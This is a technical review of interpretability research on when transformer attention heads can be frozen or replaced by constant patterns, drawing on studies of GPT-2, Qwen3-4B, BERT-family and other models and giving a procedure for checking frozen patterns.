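D is a weighted average of content factors, so one unusual token changes it little if the head gives weight to many tokens. D is also steady if the content factors are all close to 1, even when the average covers only a few tokens.

If the tokens before the current one are independent draws, as Gibson's argument assumes, the variance of D is the variance of a content factor times the sum of the squared positional weights. For example, if the content factors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of D is 0.25 times that sum.

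| Positional weights | Sum of squares | Typical variation in D |
|---|---|---|
| Equal over 10 tokens | 0.1 | 16% |
| Equal over 50 tokens | 0.02 | 7% |
| Equal over 500 tokens | 0.002 | 2% |

With a standard deviation of 2, the variation over 500 tokens would be about 9%. A broad pattern is therefore not enough on its own, and the head must also be fairly insensitive to which tokens it averages.

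Gibson also checked the argument by measuring the denominator. To compare positions fairly, Gibson put the word "the" at each current position and computed the denominator the head would have there. Within a single text, the denominator stayed moderately stable throughout, relative to its average over 1,000 texts. Its level could differ between texts, most visibly in head 2, where a sample of Java code differed from the prose. In the middle of the model's context window, the values for 1,000 web texts clustered around a common level, more tightly for some heads than for others.

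These diffuse heads are stable because no token dominates the softmax denominator, unlike near-one-hot heads, which are stable because one token does.

### A linear summary of the surrounding text

If the denominators hardly vary between texts, one set of values can serve for all of them. Gibson uses this to reduce the six heads to a single weighted sum:

1. Fix the current token as "the" and its position as the middle of the context window, which also fixes the queries.
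2. Read the six heads' denominators from one calibration text with an ordinary share of stop words (common words such as "the" and "of").
3. Replace the six sets of positional weights, which are similar, with a single median set.
4. For each neuron in the first layer's MLP and each token in the vocabulary, calculate one number from the model's weights: how much that token contributes to the neuron's input through the six heads together.

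The neuron then receives approximately `Σ_i pos_i × contribution(x_i)` from these heads. Gibson calls this approximation the contextual circuit. It is linear in that each token adds its own amount, whatever the other tokens are.

The contributions come from the model's weights, so Gibson could search for neurons that respond to context without running the model over a large body of text. The search kept neurons with at least 20 tokens whose contributions exceeded a threshold. Most of these neurons had an identifiable topic, such as astronomy, programming or religion, but some responded mainly to odd token fragments.

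One neuron separates Commonwealth from American English. Its largest positive contributions come from tokens such as "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "BBC", and its most negative ones from "favor", "color", "Center" and "mom". Gibson numbers it 704 in one place and 300 in another. Fragments such as "recogn" also make strongly positive contributions, while "recognize" makes a negative one, probably because GPT-2 splits the British spelling into pieces. The neuron hadn't activated on the calibration text, so the finding can't have come from that text.

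Gibson then compared the approximation with the true combined output of the six heads on 1,000 random web texts, again with "the" as the current token. For the typical context-sensitive neuron, the correlation was 0.95, and the approximation left 14% of the variance unexplained. With that correlation, rescaling and shifting the predictions to fit would leave only 10% unexplained. The extra 4 percentage points are probably due to a small systematic bias that Gibson reports for some neurons but can't explain.

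This is good evidence that, in the first layer and for one current token, the six heads together act as a fairly simple average of the context. The test of this approximation is demanding because it covers whole texts, which differ from each other far more than a prompt differs from a copy with one word edited.

### Where the fixed denominator fails

The denominators varied most in heads 0, 6 and 8. These heads give extra weight to stop words, so their denominators depend on how many stop words are nearby. Programming text, which has few ordinary stop words, produced outliers in heads 6 and 8.

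Gibson tested a neuron that responds to religious writing on a passage from the Bible, and the approximation consistently underestimated the six heads' contribution. Gibson attributes this to the same cause, the Bible's unusual density of stop words. The approximation worked well for an astronomy neuron tested on texts with typical densities.

A wrong denominator scales a single head's output but leaves the relative weights of the tokens unchanged. If the true value is 10% above the calibrated one, the output is 10% too large. With six heads, the errors can differ and distort the balance between heads. Gibson suggests calibrating on a programming text when the subject is code, or sorting texts into clusters with a set of denominators for each. Both remedies rely on the denominators being stable within one kind of text, rather than across all texts.

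### A fixed denominator is not a frozen pattern

Gibson's method lets the attention weights vary with the tokens. If a word with a large content factor replaces one with a small factor, the weight at that position rises, as it does in the real head. A frozen pattern keeps the old weight.

The difference can be large, even in a head whose output is steady. Suppose a head attends to 1,000 tokens with equal positional weights. Half are type A, with a content factor of 3 and a value of +1, and half are type B, with a content factor of 1 and a value of −1. The denominator is 2, so the A tokens get 0.75 of the weight and the output is 0.50.

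| Change to the text | Real output | Frozen pattern | Fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One A token becomes a B token | 0.4985 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Same tokens in a new random order | 0.500 | about 0 | 0.500 |
| New random text with 20% A tokens | −0.14 | about −0.60 | −0.10 |

Changing one token moves the output by less than 1% in all three calculations. The frozen map gives a change twice as large as the real one, but an error of 0.0015 would matter in few analyses.

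Reordering the tokens doesn't change the real head's output, but the frozen map fails completely. Its larger weights belong to the positions that used to hold A tokens, and those positions now hold A and B tokens at random. So a diffuse head can respond very little to a change while its frozen pattern predicts a large response. The stability that Gibson found is a property of the head's output and its denominator, so it doesn't justify reusing a frozen pattern from one text on another.

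### Which changes move a broad head

Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, analysed the same distinction for a single attention layer without positional information. They let the tokens be independent draws from one distribution and asked what happens as the text gets longer. The output approaches the value the layer would give if it could average over the entire distribution. They prove that the expected squared gap is at most

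`c_1 σ⁶ ln(L) / L^(c_2/σ²)`

where L is the number of tokens, σ measures how widely they vary, and c_1 and c_2 depend on the layer's matrices and the size of the vectors. The gap closes more slowly when the tokens vary more, because a few of them may then have exponentiated scores large enough to dominate the average. In a long enough text, replacing every token with a fresh draw from the same distribution hardly changes the output.

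For tokens with a Gaussian distribution, they use a result by Castin and co-workers that gives the limit exactly:

`output = V m + V Γ Kᵀ Q z`

Here m is the average token vector, Γ the tokens' covariance matrix, z the vector at the current position, and Q, K and V the query, key and value matrices. V Γ Kᵀ is the covariance between values and keys. This formula is the earlier covariance formula for a change in the query, except that it holds for changes of any size. As in the earlier calculations, the result does not depend on the length of the text.

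The formula also distinguishes two ways a change in the kind of text can move the token vectors. If every vector moves by the same amount in the same direction, only m changes, and a frozen map captures the full change in output. If every vector instead moves 10% further from the average, the second term grows by 21%, and the frozen map accounts for 10 of those 21 percentage points. The rest comes from the attention weights, which become more concentrated on the high-scoring tokens.

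Together with Gibson's measurements, this indicates that a broad head's output changes little under single-token edits or independent noise, as the earlier formulas predicted, or when the text is replaced by another of the same kind. The output can change substantially when the query changes or the mix of tokens shifts, as from prose to code. In the 1,000-token example, a new query that raised the A tokens' content factor from 3 to 4.5 would raise the output from 0.50 to 0.64. The frozen map would miss this entire increase, and the contextual circuit would need recalculating for the new query.

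These results rest on assumptions that real models violate to varying degrees. Tokens in a text are neither independent nor Gaussian, and Boursier and Boyer's bound gives no usable number for a particular head unless the bound's constants are known.

### Later layers

Gibson's evidence comes from the first layer, where a broad head's pattern is most likely to stay stable. In that layer, each key depends only on its own token and position, and the query depends only on the current token and its position. Editing an earlier word can therefore change just one key and one value, and broad patterns resist this kind of edit best.

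In later layers, earlier heads have written information about the surrounding text into every vector, so editing one word may alter the query at the current position and shift many keys in related ways. Inside the model, this small edit may amount to a new query or a new kind of context. The main open question about freezing broad heads is whether this happens in practice, and by how much. The Gemma 7B experiment ran through all the layers, but it doesn't separate changes in the attention weights from changes in the content the heads copy.

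Gibson's split of a head's score into a position part and a content part may not work for models with rotary position embeddings, such as Gemma 7B, because a head's preference between two tokens can then depend on their positions. For example, a head might favour one word over another at even positions and do the reverse at odd ones. Gibson took a preliminary look at the Pythia models and couldn't rule this out.

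Two other studies cover later layers but measure something different. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* reports that heads with higher entropy had less variable attention weights, with a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 118 eligible heads of a 144-head model. This suggests that diffuse heads are stable, but the individual weights in a diffuse pattern are small, so their variance can be small even when a large share of the total weight moves.

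Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, corrupted 30% of the text given to GPT-2 in six ways, including typing errors, random token replacement and shuffling within a window. They compared the change in each head's normalised entropy with scores for what the head normally does. Heads that scored high for induction tended to become more diffuse relative to other heads, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61 depending on the corruption. Heads that scored high for attending to the previous token tended to become less diffuse relative to other heads, with correlations from −0.20 to −0.67. The pattern varied considerably between layers.

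This suggests that a head's function affects how its pattern responds to corruption. Corruption can destroy the match that an induction head relies on, but a previous-token head needs only position. However, corrupting 30% of a text is not a slight change. Entropy also doesn't show when weight moves from one set of tokens to another of the same size, which is the most likely change in a head that is diffuse both before and after. Chan and colleagues group heads by function, so their figures don't show whether the heads that start out broad change most.

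## Which heads can run on one constant pattern for every input?

A constant pattern gives each position a fixed row of attention weights, so the text can change what a head copies but not where it attends. How well a head works this way depends partly on whether the model keeps training after the pattern is fixed, because training can adjust the model to weights that would work badly if imposed afterward.

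### Why the average is the best constant pattern

Suppose a researcher records a head's pattern A on many texts of the same length and wants a single pattern P to replace them all. Write Ā for the average of the recorded patterns, and ‖·‖² for the sum of the squares of all entries. For any choice of P,

`mean of ‖A − P‖² = mean of ‖A − Ā‖² + ‖Ā − P‖²`

We can write A − P as (A − Ā) + (Ā − P), then square it and average over inputs. The product of the two parts averages to zero because A − Ā does. This leaves the head's variance across inputs, which doesn't depend on P, plus the squared difference between Ā and P, which is zero when P = Ā. Ā is also a valid attention pattern, since averaging rows that sum to 1 gives a row that sums to 1, so it is the constant pattern with the smallest mean squared error.

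In the earlier example with two texts, where the first two tokens swap weights of 0.665 and 0.245, the average pattern has a squared error of 0.09 on each text. Using the first text's pattern for both gives errors of 0 and 0.35, or 0.18 on average. In general, a pattern from one randomly chosen text has, on average, twice the squared error of the average pattern.

Based on this result, *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* gives each replaced head its average pattern and replaces the heads with the lowest variance first. Because the result covers only the attention weights, it doesn't guarantee a small error in the head's output, which also depends on the values, or in the model's predictions.

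### Sharp heads that stay put and sharp heads that move

At any one position, the variance can also be written as a difference between two sums of squared weights:

`variance = mean of Σ_j A_j² − Σ_j Ā_j²`

The first term measures how concentrated the head's patterns are for individual texts, and the second measures how concentrated the average pattern is. The table compares three invented heads.

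| Head | Mean of Σ A² | Σ Ā² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on the previous token in every text | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 on one of 100 tokens, in a different place in each text | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Equal weight on 500 of 1,000 tokens, a different half in each text | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The first two heads are equally sharp on any single text. The first attends by position, so its average pattern is as sharp as its individual ones and can replace them. The second behaves like an induction head, and its average pattern is nearly uniform, so with that pattern the head would copy a little from every token instead of copying one particular token.

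*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) sets seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer to constant, hand-designed patterns and leaves the eighth learnable. Some of these patterns put a weight of exactly 1.0 on the current, previous or next token.

A sharp head can also be constant because its target always sits in the same place. In encoder models such as BERT, many heads attend to a special token that marks the end of the input, and the token's position normally depends on the length of the text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, averaged the patterns of such models and moved this token to the last position of every input so that a constant pattern could still attend to it.

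Variance can understate how much a head depends on content if that dependence appears at only a few positions. For example, the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to the start token except just after an apostrophe. If 1% of positions follow an apostrophe, the variance averages only about 0.02. A constant pattern would reproduce the head's default state almost perfectly but remove its response to apostrophes, where the head has most of its effect.

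### Replacing heads halfway through training

*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* tests constant patterns in language models trained from scratch. Its method is called Selective Attention Freezing, although the patterns are constant, not specific to one prompt. It has four steps:

1. Train the model with ordinary attention for half of the planned updates.
2. Run it on a small set of texts (32 texts of 4,096 tokens in the smaller model) and calculate each head's average pattern and variance.
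3. Replace the patterns of the lowest-variance heads, usually 25% of all heads, with their averages.
4. Resume training. The new patterns stay constant, but the value and output matrices of those heads continue to learn, as does the rest of the model.

To save memory, the method stores each average pattern as two lists, with a score α for each position in the text and a score ρ for each distance back from the current token. The weight that position i puts on token j is proportional to `exp(α_j + ρ_(i−j))`. The method skips heads whose average doesn't fit this form well. Compressing the patterns this way changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

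The smaller model had 124 million parameters and 144 heads. Replacing 25% of the heads raised its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by 0.77%, averaged over three training runs, and replacing 50% raised it by 2.5%. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.0%, each from a single run. Each baseline was the same model trained on the same number of tokens with ordinary attention. The researchers wanted to save computation. With 25% of heads replaced, training updates ran about 6% faster in the smaller model and 7% faster in the larger one.

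The choice of heads had a large effect. In a separate set of runs with its own baseline, replacing the 25% of heads with the lowest variance reduced performance by 0.66%, while replacing randomly chosen heads reduced it by 1.28%. The random choice took the same number of heads from each layer, so the difference doesn't come from replacing more heads in the early layers.

The content of the patterns mattered less. In a single-run comparison with the same heads, random preferences for positions and distances raised perplexity by 0.77%, compared with 0.66% for the averages. Letting the patterns keep learning after the replacement lowered perplexity by only 0.01%. With half of training left, the model could apparently use almost any reasonable way of averaging over the text in these heads.

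The researchers also deleted the same low-variance heads instead of giving them constant patterns. This reduced performance by 0.81%, only 0.14 percentage points more than constant patterns did, so the model could largely do without these heads after further training. The small drop with constant patterns is therefore weak evidence that they preserve what the heads were doing. At 50%, the gap was wider, with drops of 3.0% for deletion and 2.5% for constant patterns.

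A recall task gives better evidence that the constant heads do something useful. In this task, a model reads key-value pairs and then has to give the value for one of the keys. The researchers trained several versions of the 124M model on texts with 8 pairs, where all of them became almost perfectly accurate, and then tested them on 64 pairs. The model with constant patterns was right 54% of the time, compared with 26% for ordinary attention and 27–29% for two versions with deleted heads. But this model had no such advantage on longer texts with only 8 pairs.

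### Do low-variance heads simply have small weights?

Most of the heads the method chose in the 124M model were in the first four layers, and they were more diffuse than the other heads in those layers, with a normalised entropy of 0.837 compared with 0.678. At the 3,000th position of a text, these entropies correspond to about 800 and 230 effective tokens. The chosen heads also put less weight on the most recent 64 tokens, 19% compared with 41%. They weren't attention sinks, because they put almost no weight on the first token, although a head that always attended to the first token would have very little variance.

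Part of this preference for diffuse heads comes from the measure itself, because the variance can't be larger than the average sum of squared weights, which is small when attention is spread over many tokens. The third head in the table above moves half of its weight away from the average pattern on every text, but its variance is only 0.001. A sharp head that always attends to the same two tokens, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 on half of the texts and 0.85 and 0.15 on the rest, moves only 5% of its weight but has a variance of 0.005. Ranking by variance would therefore replace the diffuse head first.

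KL divergence, which compares two patterns by the ratios of their weights, avoids this problem. A head's KL score is the average divergence of its patterns from their mean, which equals the entropy of the mean pattern minus the average entropy of the individual patterns. The score is 0.69 nats for the diffuse head and 0.014 nats for the sharp one, which reverses the ranking.

Choosing heads by KL score gave worse results than choosing them by variance in every test. In the 124M models, it led to higher final perplexity at all three context lengths and both replacement rates. At 4,096 tokens and a 25% replacement rate, for example, perplexity rose by 1.07% instead of 0.67%. In Qwen3-4B, an existing model that the researchers didn't train further, choosing by variance gave higher accuracy in all fifteen combinations of task and replacement rate.

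To test whether variance only measures how diffuse a head is, they also replaced one head at a time in the half-trained 124M model and measured the immediate rise in loss. Across the 118 heads whose averages fitted the compact form, the rank correlation between variance and the rise in loss was 0.72. It was 0.73 after controlling for layer and 0.54 after also controlling for normalised entropy. Variance therefore predicts the rise in loss even among similarly diffuse heads, though this result comes from a single model at one point in its training.

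One possible reason variance works better than the KL score is that squared changes in weight are closer to what affects the output. With a constant pattern, the error in the head's output is `Σ_j (A_j − Ā_j) v_j`. If the changes in weight are unrelated to the values, the errors from different tokens mostly cancel, and the expected squared error is proportional to the sum of the squared weight changes, which variance measures. Under this assumption, the diffuse head that moves half its weight has a smaller output error than the sharp head that moves 5%.

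The assumption fails when a head gives more weight to tokens with a particular kind of value. In the earlier 1,000-token example, the head gave tokens with a value of +1 three times as much weight as those with −1, and its output was 0.50. If the two kinds of token appear at random positions in every text, the average pattern is uniform, and using it gives an output of about 0. The constant pattern removes the whole effect of the unequal weighting, even though the head's variance is only 0.00025. Low variance is not enough to show that a diffuse head ignores content, and comparing the head's output before and after the replacement is a safer test.

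### What a trained model tolerates

Researchers studying an existing model need to know how well its heads work with constant patterns and no further training. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* shows how much further training can change the result. The table gives the final increase in perplexity from replacing 25% of the 124M model's heads at different points, with one run for each.

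| Training completed before the replacement | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.72% |
| 40% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 0.66% |
| 60% | 0.71% |
| 75% | 0.94% |
| 100% | 8.17% |

The penalty is more than ten times larger when no training follows. Most of the adjustment seems to happen quickly. Replacing heads at the 25% point raised perplexity by 2.7% at first, but 200 updates later the gap in training loss was only about 0.006 nats, or about 0.6% in perplexity. The experiments don't show which parts of the model compensated. The replaced heads' own value matrices could have adapted, or other heads could have taken over their function.

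The best heads to replace may also depend on whether the model is trained further afterwards. The researchers tested a score that measures how much replacing a head's pattern changes the direction of the residual stream. It predicted the immediate penalty for replacing single heads better than variance did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Replacing the 25% of heads it selected carried an initial penalty of 4.1%, compared with 5.1% for those selected by variance. After the second half of training, the penalty was 0.79% for the heads selected by the score and 0.67% for those selected by variance. The score looks like the better guide for analysing a finished model, although this comparison comes from a half-trained one.

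In Qwen3-4B, using constant patterns in the 10% of heads with the lowest variance, without retraining, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.37 percentage points across five multiple-choice and classification tasks. The loss was 1.8 points at 20% of heads and 4.8 points at 30%. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 73.1% at 30%. A trained model can therefore use constant patterns in a small share of carefully chosen heads with little loss of accuracy, but the loss grows faster than the number of heads replaced.

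Hassid and colleagues replaced every head's attention pattern with its average in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are encoder models trained mainly to fill in missing words. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top for each of six tasks. Scores fell by 8% on average, and never by more than 20%. When they replaced only half of the heads, scores hardly changed. They chose that half by learning a mixing weight for each head between its real pattern and its average, then replacing the heads with the least weight on the real pattern.

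Some of these tasks need very little attention, so a small drop in score can be misleading. For the smaller RoBERTa model, the researchers also tried setting all attention weights to zero, which amounts to deleting the heads. The table gives the score on each task, and higher is better.

| Task | Real patterns | Average patterns | All heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
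| Detecting paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names (NER) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech (POS) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Constant patterns do nearly as well as real ones at finding names and labelling parts of speech, where the neighbouring words are usually enough. This fits the average patterns, about 90% of which put most of their weight on the current token or its neighbours. Constant patterns recover the smallest share of the lost performance on the two tasks that involve comparing a pair of sentences, perhaps because those tasks require finding related words wherever they occur.

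The models also did much worse at their original task of filling in missing words. The logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 in the three smaller models, so if the logarithm is natural, perplexity was about 2.7 to 4.5 times higher. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models were too specialised in this task to adapt, and point out that the drop in performance was smaller (0.44) in ELECTRA, which has a different training objective. But ELECTRA was much worse at the task to begin with, so its performance had less room to drop. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that predicting words depends more on where the heads attend than the six other tasks do.

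Models with better original scores lost more when their patterns became constant, so the 8% figure may not apply to current models, which are much stronger than those in the study.

### What a model can learn with constant patterns

Training a model with constant patterns from the start shows which tasks don't require attention that depends on the input, but it is only weak evidence of whether a normally trained head uses such attention. Much of the early work was on translation. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) replaces learned self-attention with bell-shaped patterns centred on the current token or one of its neighbours, and reports 30.3 BLEU for such a model, compared with 30.0 for the ordinary one. Its best such design uses these patterns for self-attention in both the encoder and the decoder. The decoder could still use ordinary attention to look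 up words in the source sentence, which was the model's main way of finding content.

*Synthesizer* (2020) trains attention patterns that start out random and don't depend on the tokens. In a language model, the trained patterns concentrated on a window around the current position, much like those of an ordinary transformer but smoother.

In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained language models of about 500 million parameters with constant attention patterns. They computed the queries and keys from a fixed input, either random vectors or one particular text, and took only the values from the text the model was reading. They tried this in all layers and in alternating layers.

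| Attention | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Constant in every layer, from random vectors | 84.8 | 1.3% |
| Constant in every layer, from one text | 79.1 | 1.4% |
| Constant in every other layer, from random vectors | 39.3 | 22.0% |
| Constant in every other layer, from one text | 38.5 | 20.3% |

In the LAMBADA task, a model predicts the last word of a passage, which usually requires the wider context. Accuracy on it collapsed when every layer used constant patterns, while average accuracy on seven other language tasks fell only from 51.9% to 48.0% or 50.0%. Random guessing would score 39.9% on those seven tasks, not far below the ordinary model, so they are a weak test of what the model lost.

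Models with constant patterns in alternate layers performed nearly as well as the ordinary model. When Xue and colleagues removed the constant layers from the trained models, perplexity rose into the tens of thousands or higher, so those layers still contributed. The ordinary layers presumably handled the lookups that depend on content. A model with ordinary attention only in its last layer and random constant patterns in the rest still predicted Wikipedia text fairly well, but its accuracy on LAMBADA was zero.

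Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared two kinds of random attention that are easy to confuse. Their Frozen-QK model keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else. Its patterns aren't constant, because the queries and keys still depend on the vectors that the model feeds into those matrices. Their MixiT model has a truly constant mixing matrix, which they fill with random numbers and never train. (It isn't quite an attention pattern, since some of its entries can be negative.)

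| Model | Following chains of earlier matches | Retrieving a value by its key | Log perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.99% | 100% | 2.78 |
| Frozen-QK | 96.73% | 97.01% | 3.07 |
| MixiT | 48.58% | 11.24% | 3.73 |

The first two columns show accuracy on tasks that transformers usually solve with induction heads. Frozen-QK nearly matches the ordinary model on both, and Dong and colleagues found that it forms induction heads during training. The rest of the model can learn to write vectors into the residual stream that produce a match when they pass through the random query and key matrices. MixiT can't do this because its attention weights don't depend on the text.

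MixiT did at least as well as the ordinary model on tasks that don't require such a search. It added ten-digit numbers with perfect accuracy and classified the sentiment of reviews with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for the ordinary model. The two numbers in each addition problem always had the same number of digits, so digits with the same place value were always the same distance apart.

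## How can one check a frozen pattern for a given head and prompt?

Freezing a head's attention pattern can be safe for one change and unsafe for another, so a check has to start from the change the researcher intends to make. It also needs a direction along which to measure the head's output, because much of that output may not matter for the question. A natural choice is the gradient of the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two candidate words' logits, with respect to the head's output. Someone tracing features can instead use the direction that a later feature reads.

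### A procedure

1. Record the head's attention scores and weights at the position, and note the maximum weight, the second-largest weight and the margin. With a large margin, small score changes can't redirect the head (the earlier bounds give the amount it can absorb). A margin near zero makes freezing risky if the leading tokens have different values. A low maximum weight settles little, since a diffuse head may be stable or not depending on what changes.
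2. Measure the value spread. Multiply each source token's vector by W_OV, take its dot product with the chosen direction, and calculate the standard deviation of the results, weighted by the pattern. If the spread is close to zero, small shifts of weight hardly matter along this direction. Look at the values of barely attended tokens too, because a large change could move weight onto them.
3. Make the intended change in the model and save the vectors that now reach the head. Earlier heads should be free to respond, so that these are the vectors the real model would produce. Calculate the head's output from them twice, once with the recorded weights and once with recomputed weights. Treat normalisation the same way both times. The two outputs then differ only because of the weights, by `Σ_j (A′_j − A_j) v′_j`, where A′ is the new pattern and v′ the new values.
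4. Compare this gap with the real change in the head's output, and calculate the total variation distance between the two patterns. Then run the later layers from each output to see whether the gap affects the model's answer.
5. Repeat with the change scaled down, for example to 1%, 10% and 50% of its full size. The two outputs always agree at size zero. If they move apart at different rates from the start, the small-change claim fails. If they stay together at first, the size at which they part is the limit of the frozen pattern for this kind of change.
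6. Repeat on other texts, including ordinary text that has nothing to do with the original task.

The comparison of weights and outputs can come out in four ways:

| Weight moved | Gap between outputs | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Small | The frozen pattern is adequate for this change. |
| Little | Large | A small share of the weight reached or left a token with a very different value. This can happen when a head leaves an attention sink. |
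| Much | Small | The tokens contribute similar amounts along this direction, or their differences happened to cancel. Try another direction and other sizes. |
| Much | Large | The head now gathers different information, and the frozen pattern gives the wrong answer. |

Applying only part of the change between two activations helps locate the point where a head switches. But the resulting vector may be one that the model never produces on any text, so these intermediate sizes are weaker evidence of how the head behaves on natural inputs.

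Repeating the check on very similar prompts can also give false confidence. Luger and colleagues suspected that one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends to the place that doesn't belong in a list. They wrote 185 sentences stating that five cities were all in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some examples didn't involve places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region.

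### Three heads worked through

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Each head attends to tokens whose values along the chosen direction are either +1 or −1.

| Head | Weights | Maximum weight | Margin | Value spread | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.99 on a +1 token, 0.01 on a −1 token | 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Tied | 0.5 on a +1 token, 0.5 on a −1 token | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
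| Diffuse | 0.01 on each of 100 tokens, half +1 and half −1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

From these readings alone, the sharp head looks safe, and the other two look equally risky.

Suppose the researcher replaces the vector of one token whose value is −1 with a vector from another prompt. The full replacement raises the token's attention score by 6 and its value from −1 to 0. Moving the vector only 10% of the way to the new one raises the score by 0.6 and the value to −0.9.

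| Head | Size of change | Weight moved | Output with frozen pattern | Output with recomputed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10% | 0.008 | 0.981 | 0.966 |
| Sharp | 50% | 0.159 | 0.985 | 0.747 |
| Sharp | 100% | 0.793 | 0.990 | 0.197 |
| Tied | 10% | 0.146 | 0.050 | −0.227 |
| Tied | 50% | 0.453 | 0.250 | −0.429 |
| Tied | 100% | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.002 |
| Diffuse | 10% | 0.008 | 0.001 | −0.006 |
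| Diffuse | 50% | 0.159 | 0.005 | −0.076 |
| Diffuse | 100% | 0.793 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The sharp and diffuse heads move exactly the same share of their weight at every edit size. The edited token starts with 0.01 of the weight in both heads, and its softmax weight depends only on its exponentiated score and the total of the other exponentiated scores, whether that total comes from one token or from 99.

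At 10% of full size, the sharp head's frozen output is off by only 0.015, against an output of 0.98. But the frozen map predicts a slight rise in the output, which actually falls. This error is acceptable for checking whether the head still delivers its main token, but not for finding which way the edited token pushes the output. At full size, the head has switched to the edited token, and the frozen map is wrong for both purposes.

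The tied head fails the check at every size of change. For the diffuse head, the outputs agree well at 10%, less well at 50%, and well again at full size. The agreement at full size is accidental. The edited token then has 80% of the weight, but its new value of 0 is almost the same as the average of the other tokens' values, so the output barely changes. Along another direction the gap could be large, and a researcher who tested only the full change and looked only at the output would miss this.

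Changing the query gives a different result from editing a source token. Suppose a new destination vector raises the score of every −1 token by 1 and lowers the score of every +1 token by 1. The frozen map predicts no change for any head, but the sharp head's output falls from 0.98 to 0.86, and the outputs of the tied and diffuse heads fall from 0 to −0.76. The diffuse head's error was 0.007 after the 10% edit to one source token, but here it is 0.76, the same as the tied head's.

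### Rebuilding the output

Published methods cover different parts of this procedure. Reconstructing the model's output tests the frozen pattern only when nothing has been changed, and in that case recomputing the pattern gives the same result.

Golden obtained the whole-model reconstructions described earlier by "detaching" the softmax weights and the other nonlinear parts. The software runs the model as usual but treats them as constants when it takes derivatives. Because the models he chose have no constant terms in their linear layers, those derivatives are the matrices that rebuild the output.

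The remaining error comes from rounding. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error was about one part in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic and one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. Golden reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the same paper. The error shrinks as precision increases, as expected of an algebraic identity. The reconstruction is therefore not evidence for any of the three claims about small changes, large changes and other inputs.

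Golden argues that validity near the input matters less for language models than for image models, because real text consists of separate tokens and never falls between them. This is a reasonable defence of using the matrices to describe a single prompt. It doesn't cover activation edits, which can fall between tokens. Swapping one token for another is also a large change, and the matrices aren't guaranteed to be accurate after it.

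In a pilot experiment, Golden applied the matrices from one text to another. He took the map for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer, multiplied it by the input vectors of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the new prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco", so the map evidently carries the concept to a new text. Testing whether the map predicts what the model would do there would require comparing the map's output with the model's own, which this experiment didn't do.

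### Interventions with the patterns still frozen

Ameisen and colleagues tested their frozen-attention graphs against changes of a realistic size, in three ways:

- They removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The graph assigns each feature an influence on the output, summed over all the paths between them. This influence predicted the effect of removal better than the feature's direct connection to the output did, and both predicted it better than how active the feature was.
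- For pairs of features, they compared the graph's influence of the first on the second with what happened to the second when they removed the first. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts.
- They made the same change to the real model and to the substitute model that the graphs describe, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. The agreement worsened with each further layer, gradually in direction and severely in size.

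The two figures for one layer later are consistent. If the error is measured relative to the squared size of the real effect, a cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36, however well the sizes match. So most of the error one layer later probably comes from direction rather than size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes go wrong in later layers because the substitute model doesn't recompute its normalisation factors.

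Ameisen and colleagues kept the real model's attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments. They say the same about the layer-by-layer comparison, but not specifically about the correlation of 0.72. If the patterns were fixed in all three tests, none of these figures measures the error introduced by freezing attention.

Holding the patterns fixed also makes part of the test easy to pass. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C. With fixed patterns, A affects B through fixed weights that are already in the graph, so suppressing A is almost guaranteed to lower B. Ameisen and colleagues call such direct connections "nearly forced to be confirmed". Checking whether C then falls is a real test, but mainly of the substitute for the MLPs.

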